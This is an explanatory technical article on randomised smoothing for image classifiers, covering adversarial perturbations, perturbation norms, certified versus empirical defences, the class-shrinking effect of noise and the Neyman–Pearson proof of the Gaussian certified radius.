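# Randomised smoothing: certified robustness to adversarial perturbations, and gradients for non-differentiable functions

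## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and the tools needed

Randomised smoothing is a technique in machine learning and optimisation that replaces a function's output at a point x with the mean output over many copies of x, each with different random noise added. The averaged function changes more gradually than the original, which is useful in two ways. For a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, it makes it possible to prove that no small change to the input can change the answer. For a rule that outputs only 0 or 1, averaging provides a slope that the rule itself lacks. The first use responds to a weakness of neural networks.

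### Adversarial perturbations

An image classifier f takes an image as a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a class f(x). An adversarial perturbation is a deliberately chosen change δ, small by some measure, that makes f(x + δ) wrong although f(x) was right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported such changes in deep networks and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the shortest δ that would make the network assign an image to a class they had chosen, while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. For every network and every image they tried, they found a δ that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich.

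The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of the network GoogLeNet, then moved every value in that direction by the same amount, about one level in 255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two images look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% (figures from *Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

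Goodfellow and colleagues explain why small perturbations can have large effects by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose all d weights have magnitude m, and an attacker moves each input value by an amount a, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every product then shifts in the same direction, so the total moves by a·m·d. Each value moves by only a, but the effect on the total grows with the number of values. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the total by only about a·m·√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the random changes typically move the total about 388 times less than the attacker's do. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close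 enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. Their attack, which assumes linearity and takes little computation, worked on a wide variety of models.

A classifier can tolerate heavy random noise yet fail under a much smaller adversarial change. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, necessarily so because they searched until each image was misclassified. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Randomised smoothing uses this tolerance of random noise to protect classifiers against adversarial changes. The weakness persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in convolutional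 networks, a standard design for images.

### Measuring a perturbation

A proof needs an exact meaning for "small". Researchers mostly use one of four measures, which they call norms (the fourth is not strictly a norm, but the name has stuck):

- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²);
- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change;
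- the ℓ0 norm is the number of coordinates that change at all.

For a given norm, the ball of radius r around x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc for ℓ2, a diamond for ℓ1 and a square for ℓ∞.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Changing k pixels by the same amount a gives an ℓ2 norm of a√k, so at a fixed norm the change per pixel shrinks with the square root of the number of pixels changed. The table gives all four norms for three perturbations, counting each colour value separately. The last column shows the same kind of perturbation as the panda example.

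| Norm | 1 value by 255 levels | 1,000 values by 8 levels | 150,528 values by 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.52 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 31.4 | 590 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 1,000 | 150,528 |

The three are close in ℓ2 norm but very different in the other norms, so a guarantee in one norm may be weak in another. The panda attack changes every pixel very slightly, while *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) describes attacks that change a few pixels strongly. Changing a single random pixel was often enough, after a few tries, to fool classifiers of low-resolution images. For high-resolution images, about 50 pixels were enough.

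A norm is only a proxy for whether the picture still shows the same thing. Two photographs of one object from different viewpoints are far apart in every norm above, so a certificate for a small ball around one does not cover the other. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) corrects the common misunderstanding that adversarial perturbations must be invisible. An adversarial example has to cause a mistake, and the norm is kept small so that we can safely assume the true class has not changed.

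### Empirical and certified defences

An empirical defence is one that has held up against the attacks people have tried on it. The most successful is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network the right answer for them. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result doesn't show how well the network would withstand a stronger attack, and Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences in the literature.

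A certified defence comes with a proof, called a certificate, that f(x + δ) = f(x) for a given input x and every perturbation δ with norm at most r, including perturbations from attacks not yet invented. The usual assumption is that the attacker knows the model fully and is limited only in the size of the perturbation. In use, the defender has only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still covers the original image because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved the image by at most r, the original is within r of the received image, and if the prediction is constant over that distance, both images have the same prediction.

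A verification method is sound if it never issues a certificate when an adversarial perturbation exists, and complete if it always issues one when no such perturbation exists. A sound but incomplete method may refuse to certify an input that is safe. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), also distinguishes deterministic methods, which are always sound, from probabilistic ones, which may wrongly certify an input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Randomised smoothing, as used in practice on neural networks, is probabilistic and incomplete.

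Around 2019, only incomplete methods could handle large networks. Most networks contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Once the on-or-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and standard software can quickly decide whether a bad input exists. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and in the worst case an exact method must check them all. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general.

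Cleverer search helped exact verification. The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) starts without the ReLU conditions and brings them in only as needed. It was used to verify properties of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. By 2019 exact methods could handle networks with about 100,000 activations (the outputs of internal units), though according to Cohen and colleagues, only if training had restricted what the networks could represent. Training also affected speed. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that exact verification was fast on networks trained with a related relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones.

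Conservative methods gave up completeness for speed. Many of them overestimate the set of values each layer can produce, pass that estimate to the next layer, and certify the input as safe if the final set contains no output that gives a wrong class. The estimates tend to be loose, and there is a theoretical reason not to expect a general fix. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would. In 2019 none of these methods was practical on networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

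Exact verification has since advanced considerably. The tasks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) include some on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. But exact verification still takes a lot of computation. In tests on six networks for small images, all trained specifically for certified robustness, the verifier that went on to win the competition reached its 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, including 14.33% of the tasks for one network.

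### Certified accuracy

To compare defences, researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It never increases as r grows. One of the six networks just mentioned classified 83.54% of its test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 was 66.04%.

Both conditions in the definition are needed, because a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every input "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every input. Real classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists a certified ratio of 70.06% and an accuracy of 56.08% for a smoothed ImageNet classifier at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, so at least 13.98%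 of the images had a certificate for the wrong class.

### Gaussian noise and averages

The noise in randomised smoothing is usually Gaussian. A Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ follows the familiar bell curve, with about 68% of its values within σ of zero and 95% within 2σ. The standard Gaussian has σ = 1, and its density, the height of the bell at z, is

φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π).

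The cumulative distribution function Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z, which is the area under the bell to the left of z. So Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The slope of Φ is φ. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ maps a probability back to a point, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, but slowly. The certified radius will turn out to be σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability that f gives the winning answer under noise, so it grows with p in the same way.

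For an image x, the noise is a vector ε with an independent Gaussian of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, written ε ~ N(0, σ²I). The noise has no preferred direction, and its component along any line through x is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. This can reduce a problem about shifting an image with 150,528 values to one involving only a one-dimensional Gaussian and the length of the shift.

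The expectation E[F(x + ε)] is the average of F(x + ε) over all possible noise vectors ε, weighted by how likely each one is. If F returns only 0 or 1, its expectation is the probability that it returns 1. We cannot compute the expectation exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it by drawing many noise vectors, running the network on each noisy copy of x and averaging the outputs.

### The gradient, and a rule that has none to offer

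The gradient ∇F(x) collects the rates at which F changes as each coordinate of x changes on its own. For a small step δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ,

so the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. Training a neural network consists largely of computing the gradient of its error and stepping the other way. The panda attack used the signs of a gradient too.

Let h(x) = 1 if x is at least 2, and h(x) = 0 otherwise. At x = 1.9, any step shorter than 0.1 leaves the output at 0, so the derivative is 0. It is also 0 at x = −50. An optimiser searching for an input where h returns 1 therefore gets no information from the derivative about how far away the threshold is or which way to move. At x = 2, a step of length s to the right changes nothing, but a step of length s to the left changes the output by 1. That is a rate of 1/s, which grows without bound as s shrinks, so the derivative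 does not exist there. With more inputs, the gradient is likewise 0 on both sides of the boundary where the output changes, and an optimiser will practically never land exactly on that boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this practical problem in their work on the panda. Their attack uses the sign function, whose derivative is also zero or undefined everywhere, so when they trained a network against the attack, gradient descent could not account for how the attack would change as the network changed.

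Whether a classifier f returns class c is a 0-or-1 function of the input, as is a binary-valued rule h. Both functions are constant except where they jump between 0 and 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise added to the input replaces the jumps with slopes, which makes randomised smoothing useful in two ways. For f, averaging gives a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often under noise. A limit on how steep the slopes can be then gives a robustness certificate for g without any analysis of the network inside f. For h, averaging gives the probability h_σ(x) that h returns 1 under noise. An optimiser can follow the gradient of this probability, whereas the gradient of h is zero wherever it exists.

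## The smoothed classifier

With any classifier as the base classifier f, and σ as the noise level, the exact definition of the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f labels 62% of a photograph's noisy copies "cat", 30% "dog" and 8% "fox". Then g returns "cat", and the top-class probability p is 0.62. The label f gives the clean photograph does not affect g's output or p, because the noise is exactly zero with probability zero.

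Geometrically, the base classifier divides the input space into regions, one per class, and a region may consist of many separate pieces. With a Gaussian cloud of width σ centred on x, the probability P(f(x + ε) = c) is the share of the cloud inside the region of class c. The smoothed classifier g returns the class whose region holds the largest share. A small shift of x moves the cloud by the same amount, so the shares change only gradually.

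For images, nearly all of the noisy samples lie far from x. A noise vector has a length close to σ√d, which is about 97 for an image with 150,528 values and σ = 0.25. The adversarial perturbations of interest are much smaller, with ℓ2 norms around 1. One interpretation, from Cohen and colleagues, is that the large random changes drown out the small adversarial one.

The smoothed classifier g is deterministic, even though the noise is random. For a given f, σ and x, the vote shares are fixed numbers, so g(x) is a fixed class (undefined in the case of a tie). Only our estimates of the shares are random.

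### Votes and scores

Most networks compute a score for each class, with the scores adding up to 1, and return the class with the highest score. Hard smoothing, defined above, discards the scores and counts votes. Soft smoothing averages the scores over the noise and returns the class with the highest average. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, write both as one formula by treating a vote as a score of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. The same certificate then applies to soft smoothing, with average scores in place of vote shares.

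Hard and soft smoothing can disagree. Suppose f prefers class A on 60% of the noisy copies, with a score of only 0.55, and class B on the other 40%, with a score of 0.95. A wins the vote by 60% to 40%. But A's average score is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so soft smoothing returns B, because f is much more confident on the copies where it prefers B. An attack on a hard-smoothed classifier can use the soft version as a stand-in, because scores have gradients and single votes don't.

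### From heuristic to proof

Researchers proposed classifying an input by a vote over noisy copies of it before anyone had proved that the method works. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) made nine altered copies of an image of a handwritten 0, each of which a network misread as a different digit. They then sampled 10,000 points from a small hypercube around each copy, and the network still labelled most of those points 0. Cao and Gong therefore proposed to classify every image by a majority vote over such a hypercube, made as large as possible without lowering accuracy on clean images. With this defence, targeted attacks that had always fooled the network succeeded less than 20% of the time on digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker who adapted to the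 defence by doubling the size of the changes succeeded up to 64% of the time on digits.

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) added noise before every convolution layer of a network and averaged the class scores over several runs. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, their network was 86.1% accurate, compared with 48% for the best earlier defence they tested and under 10% with no defence. Neither method guaranteed robustness to other attacks.

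The first guarantee came from differential privacy, a standard for computations on databases. A computation meets the standard if it is random enough that changing one record alters the probability of any result by at most a factor eᵃ, plus a small constant b. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise is strong enough to meet the standard for every perturbation up to a given size, the same limit applies to each class's average score. With b = 0, a perturbation can at worst divide the highest class's average by eᵃ and multiply another class's by eᵃ, so the prediction cannot change if the highest average is more than e²ᵃ times every other.

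Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on a large ImageNet network. They put the noise into a small separate network in front of the classifier, so they didn't have to train the large one from scratch. The combination had a certified accuracy of about 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, but the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii by using the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Cohen and colleagues then derived the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone, and gave the method its present name. Suppose f gives one class 90% of the votes and a single rival 10%. Improvements in the proof alone raise the radius for this classifier from at most 0.39σ, under the conditions of Lecuyer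 and colleagues for Gaussian noise, to 1.03σ with the formula of Li, Wang and colleagues and 1.28σ with that of Cohen and colleagues.

### Similar techniques

Training on noisy images changes the weights of f and is separate from smoothing. People usually combine the two because a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify the noisy copies used in the vote. Without smoothing, the noise-trained network classifies each clean image once, and its decision boundary may still pass very close to that image. In tests on four image datasets, *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that noise-trained networks without smoothing often withstood a standard attack about as well as smoothed ones, especially at low noise levels. Some of the resistance measured in such tests therefore comes from the training, although only smoothing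 provides the certificate.

Adding a single random draw of noise at test time is not enough either. Li, Wang and colleagues remark that one draw suffices if the user wants a class but no radius. But one draw returns the winning class only with probability p. In the cat example it returns a different class 38% of the time, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly will soon get one.

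An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks on one input, whereas smoothing averages the outputs of one network on many inputs. An ensemble therefore takes more storage. Liu and colleagues point out that AlexNet takes up 240 MB, so a hundred versions of it would need 24 GB. More importantly, averaging several networks does not limit how abruptly the output can change between neighbouring inputs, whereas smoothing does. An ensemble can itself be used as f, and the smoothed ensemble then has this limit.

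Label smoothing is an unrelated training technique that makes the target scores less extreme, for instance by changing them from 1 for the right class and 0 for the other nine to 0.91 and 0.01. Unlike randomised smoothing, it adds no noise to the input and does not average predictions.

### Three decision boundaries

Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier f changes none of its predictions, so g = f for every σ. Only the noise component perpendicular to the decision boundary affects the votes, and that component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If x is at distance D from the boundary, the class on its side therefore gets a share Φ(D/σ) of the votes, which is more than half whenever D > 0. The noise changes only how the votes split, which is 84% to 16% at a distance of σ and 54% to 46% at 0.1σ.

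Now suppose f is right everywhere near x except in a thin slab of width 0.1 centred on x, which extends without limit in all other directions. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy stays inside the slab if the noise across it is less than 0.05, or 0.2σ, in either direction, which has probability 2Φ(0.2) − 1 ≈ 0.16. The surrounding class gets the other 84% of the votes, so the slab disappears from g. A region 0.1 wide in two directions gets 2.5% of the votes, and one 0.1 wide in three directions gets 0.4%.

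Voting corrects isolated errors this way, but it also removes correctly labelled regions of the same shape. With two classes, a slab must be about 1.35σ wide, or 0.34 here, for its class to get half the votes even at the slab's centre.

In the third case, class A occupies the quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and class B has everything else. A noisy copy lands in A only if both coordinates stay positive, so A's share of the votes is

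Φ(x₁/σ) · Φ(x₂/σ).

At the corner, this probability is a quarter. On the diagonal, at a distance t from each edge, A wins when Φ(t/σ)² > ½, which means t > σΦ⁻¹(√½) ≈ 0.545σ. Far from the corner, the boundary barely moves. At 2σ inside one edge, A wins from about 0.03σ inside the other. Smoothing therefore rounds off the corner and assigns the area outside the curve to B. The boundary moves further where more faces meet. If ten faces meet at right angles, a point on the diagonal must be more than about 1.5σ from every face for A to win.

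### Shrinking regions and unequal accuracy

With two classes, the corner is one case of a general rule about convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Any point outside a convex region or on its edge lies on a flat boundary that has the whole region on one side. A Gaussian cloud centred on that point has half its mass on each side of this boundary, so the region gets at most half the votes. Smoothing therefore never enlarges a convex region, and it shrinks every one except a half-space, the region of a linear classifier.

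With more than two classes, the effect of smoothing also depends on which classes occupy the neighbouring regions. If the four quadrants belong to four different classes, smoothing gives each class the same probability at the corner, and no boundary moves.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove versions of this "shrinking phenomenon" for any number of classes. If a class occupies a ball of radius R in d dimensions and there are c classes, its region vanishes once σ exceeds R√c/√d. The noise has a typical length of about σ√d, so when this is well above R, most noisy copies land outside the ball even if x is at its centre. For two classes and R = 1, they calculate that the region disappears at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at 0.141 in 50. They also treat unbounded regions that fit inside a cone. The tip of a solid cone recedes in proportion to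 σ, as the corner of the quadrant does. With the dimension and number of classes of CIFAR-10, a region shrinks at large σ if it fits in a cone whose sides make an angle of less than 83.2° with its axis, which is nearly a half-space.

These theorems depend on the shape of the regions, which nobody knows for a large network. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 all lie in a ball of radius √d/2, and Mohapatra and colleagues deduce that a class confined to this ball cannot have any certified inputs once σ reaches 0.708. Yet with σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 12% of their ImageNet test images and certified them at a radius of 3. The regions of those classes must extend well beyond the ball, presumably because the network was trained on noisy images that lie outside it.

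Gao and colleagues found a related loss in how well a classifier can fit its training data. In their model of training with noise, the label predicted at each point is a weighted vote of the training labels, and the weights fall with distance as the noise density does. They prove that the model can fit any labelling if the noise is below a threshold set by the positions of the training points, but cannot fit some labellings above it. For example, a point labelled 1 might lie between two points labelled 0, each at distance s. With Gaussian noise, its own vote has weight 1 and its neighbours' votes together have weight 2e^(−s²/2σ²), so the model mislabels it once σ exceeds about 0.85s. Gao and colleagues also trained neural networks on digits with random labels. The networks fitted every label without noise, but fewer as σ grew.

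If some regions shrink more than others, accuracy will fall unevenly. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with networks they trained and smoothed at the same σ. Misclassified images count as 0 in the table's mean certified radius.

| σ | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
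| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 |

The gap between the best and worst classes grows from about 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1. In one comparison at σ = 1, the smoothed classifier recognised 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. Beyond σ = 0.5, extra noise doesn't increase the average radius, because the classifier misclassifies more images.

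Shrinkage may not explain the whole gap. The theorems hold f fixed, but here each σ had its own network. Heavy noise also destroys the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. A second experiment held f fixed, using networks trained only on clean images. Without smoothing, the CIFAR-10 network had at least 78% accuracy on every class. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 98% on one class and 0% on more than three quarters of the classes, so it must have assigned most images to a few classes.

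Training with noise therefore removes much of the imbalance between classes, but using more noisy copies of each image doesn't remove the rest. At σ = 0.5, training on 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 52%, but training on 50 copies reduced it to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend limiting σ and fitting the training noise to the geometry of the data. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap between classes "a serious fairness issue" that must be fixed before randomised smoothing is fully usable in practice.

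## The certified radius and its proof

Cohen and colleagues proved the following theorem. Suppose that, under noise ε ~ N(0, σ²I), f(x + ε) equals class A with probability at least p_A, and equals each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If we know only the top-class probability p, we can use the fact that the other classes share the remaining 1 − p of the votes, so none of them has more than that. Setting p_B = 1 − p, and noting that Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), shortens the formula to

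R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. At p = 0.5 the radius is 0.

Using the runner-up's actual share can only lengthen the radius. For the photograph with 62% of the votes for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 8% for "fox", the long formula gives 0.41σ and the short one 0.31σ. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the long formula can also give a radius when the winner has less than half the votes. With 45% for the winner and at most 30% for any rival, it gives 0.20σ. Cohen and colleagues still used the short formula in their experiments because they had observed that the votes A does not get usually go to a single runner-up, which makes 1 − p close to p_B.

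### What the theorem requires

The theorem holds for any function f. The network can have any architecture and any training, its output can jump at any number of points, and it can be random. This generality is useful because nobody knows which regularity conditions a large modern network satisfies. The function need not be a trained classifier. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) treats a whole learning algorithm as the function and randomises its training data, which protects predictions against tampering with that data. The number of dimensions d does not appear in the formula for the radius.

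The only conditions are that the noise is Gaussian, with the same σ in every coordinate, and that p is the true probability or a lower bound on it. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) uses a hypothetical genie who reveals the true probabilities, but sampling gives only a lower bound that is correct with high probability.

The proof below also requires the noise level σ to be the same at x and at x + δ. If σ is chosen separately for each image, an attacker who changes the image may change σ too. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) allows a separate σ for each image by using two smoothed models and a different proof. The first model chooses σ and certifies that this choice stays the same within some radius, and the second classifies the image using that σ. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

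Finally, p must be computed from every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) proves that the formula fails completely if we discard the copies that break some rule and compute p from the rest, because for any p between ½ and 1, some filter leaves the winner with a share p even though the decision boundary is arbitrarily close to x. For example, a one-dimensional filter might keep only points more than 10σ to the left of x, where f returns A, and points more than 10.2σ to the right, where f returns B. About 88% of the retained copies are on the left, so the short formula would give a radius of 1.2σ. But the two regions are mirror images about a point only 0.1σ to the right of x, and beyond that point B wins. We can fix this by computing each class's share out of all the draws, including the discarded ones. Both shares are then tiny, but the long formula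 gives (σ/2)(−10 + 10.2) = 0.1σ, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

### The classifier that does worst

For the proof with two classes, A and B, fix a perturbation δ. Let X = x + ε be a noisy copy of the original input and Y = x + δ + ε a noisy copy of the perturbed one. Given that f(X) = A with probability p > ½, we want to show that f(Y) = A with probability above ½ as well. We know nothing else about f, so we consider all classifiers that return A with probability p on X, and find the one that returns A with the lowest probability on Y. If that lowest probability is above ½, then every classifier in this set, including f, returns A on Y with probability above ½.

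Choosing a classifier here means choosing the region S that it labels A. The region has to contain a share p of the distribution of X, and the worst region contains as little as possible of the distribution of Y. Suppose for a moment that the input space consists of only four cells:

| Cell | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Ratio, Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
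| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

With p = 0.7, cells 1 and 2 hold enough of X and only 0.3 of Y. Cells 1, 3 and 4 also hold 0.7 of X, but they hold 0.8 of Y. The worst case for the defender is found by taking cells in increasing order of their ratio of Y to X until they hold p of X. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which a bag is filled with the items that have the best value per unit of weight, and the last item may be cut to fit. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model as one that assigns the class to points that are likely around the clean input but unlikely around the perturbed one.

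The general rule is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933. Let μ_X and μ_Y be the densities of X and Y. Let S be the set of points z where μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) ≤ t, with t chosen so that S contains exactly a share p of X. Then any region T containing at least a share p of X contains at least as much of Y as S does.

To prove it, compare the two regions where they differ. T has some points that S lacks, and at those points μ_Y is more than t times μ_X. T also lacks some points of S, where μ_Y is at most t times μ_X. Therefore

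P(Y ∈ T) − P(Y ∈ S) ≥ t · [P(X ∈ T) − P(X ∈ S)],

and the right-hand side is at least 0 because T contains at least as much of X as S does. The argument also covers a random f, which may label a point A only some of the time.

The statistical tests that Neyman and Pearson studied give another way to understand the result. Suppose a detector receives one noisy image and has to decide whether the noise was centred on x or on x + δ. It raises an alarm when f returns B. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − p, and the lemma gives the highest detection rate possible at that false-alarm rate. The worst classifier for the defender is therefore the best possible detector of the attack. When δ is short compared with σ, the two noise distributions overlap so much that even the best detector misses the attack more than half the time, so A keeps its majority.

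### From the lemma to the radius

For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the densities is

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( [δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2] / σ² ).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It increases in that direction and is constant at right angles to it. The region where the ratio is at most t is therefore a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, so the worst f is a linear classifier.

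It remains to find where the boundary lies. Let u be the distance of a noisy copy from x, measured along δ. For X, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The half-space must contain a share p of X, so its boundary is at u = σΦ⁻¹(p). For Y, u has the same standard deviation but its mean is ‖δ‖, because the whole cloud has moved towards the boundary by that distance. The share of Y that is still on A's side is

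Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is the smallest share that A can have at x + δ. It exceeds ½ exactly when the expression inside the outer Φ is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). This proves the two-class theorem, since δ was arbitrary.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 from x. A perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce A's share from 90% to no less than 75%, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. At length 1, the guaranteed share is 24%, so A could lose the majority vote.

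The same expression works for other voting rules. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* considers a filter that marks an input as unsafe when the "unsafe" share exceeds a small threshold τ. Replacing ½ by τ gives an "unsafe" verdict a certified radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, this radius is 2.56σ, twice that of a majority vote, but the filter also marks more harmless inputs as unsafe.

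For more than two classes, the proof uses the lemma twice. A's share at x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), as before. By the mirror-image argument, the share of any other class B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). B reaches this bound if its region is a half-space perpendicular to δ, on the side δ points towards. The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), and A's share is larger than B's for any shorter perturbation. This holds for every other class, so A has the largest share. In the worst case for the cat photograph, "cat" and "dog" occupy two half-spaces and "fox" the narrow strip between them. After a shift of 0.41σ towards the "dog" region, "cat" and "dog" each have about 46% of the votes.

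### How the radius grows with p

The radius is finite for every p below 1 and tends to infinity as p approaches 1. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so p = 1 only if f returns A everywhere except on a set of zero volume, in which case no perturbation can change the vote. If p is even slightly less than 1, f might return B throughout a half-space in the direction the attacker has chosen, and moving x far enough in that direction would make B the winner.

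Large radii require p to be extremely close to 1. A radius of 2σ requires 97.7% of the votes and a radius of 4σ requires 99.997%, so going from 2σ to 4σ means reducing the share of votes for other classes by a factor of about 700.

At a fixed p, the radius is proportional to σ, but heavier noise usually lowers p. A classifier with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 has a certified radius of 0.58. With σ = 1, p = 0.72 is enough for the same radius.

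The lecture notes *Certified Defenses III* (2019) show how much Φ⁻¹ contributes to the certified radius. They first bound how fast a vote share can change with x, using a single bound that holds for every x, and get a radius proportional to p_A − p_B. This radius is only 0.63σ even at p_A = 1. The notes then give a second proof of the full theorem, using a bound on the gradient that depends on the current vote share.

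### Tightness

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the largest possible given the information used. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the stated probabilities at x for which g(x + δ) is not A. With two classes, this is the half-space classifier constructed in the proof above. Its boundary lies at distance R from x in the direction of δ, so x + δ is beyond it.

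This holds in every direction, so the perturbations we can certify from p_A and p_B form exactly an ℓ2 ball. Extending the ball in any direction would require more information about f. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) calls the certificate the tightest available given only the prediction probability. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the worst-case bound is the same for any two functions with the same p.

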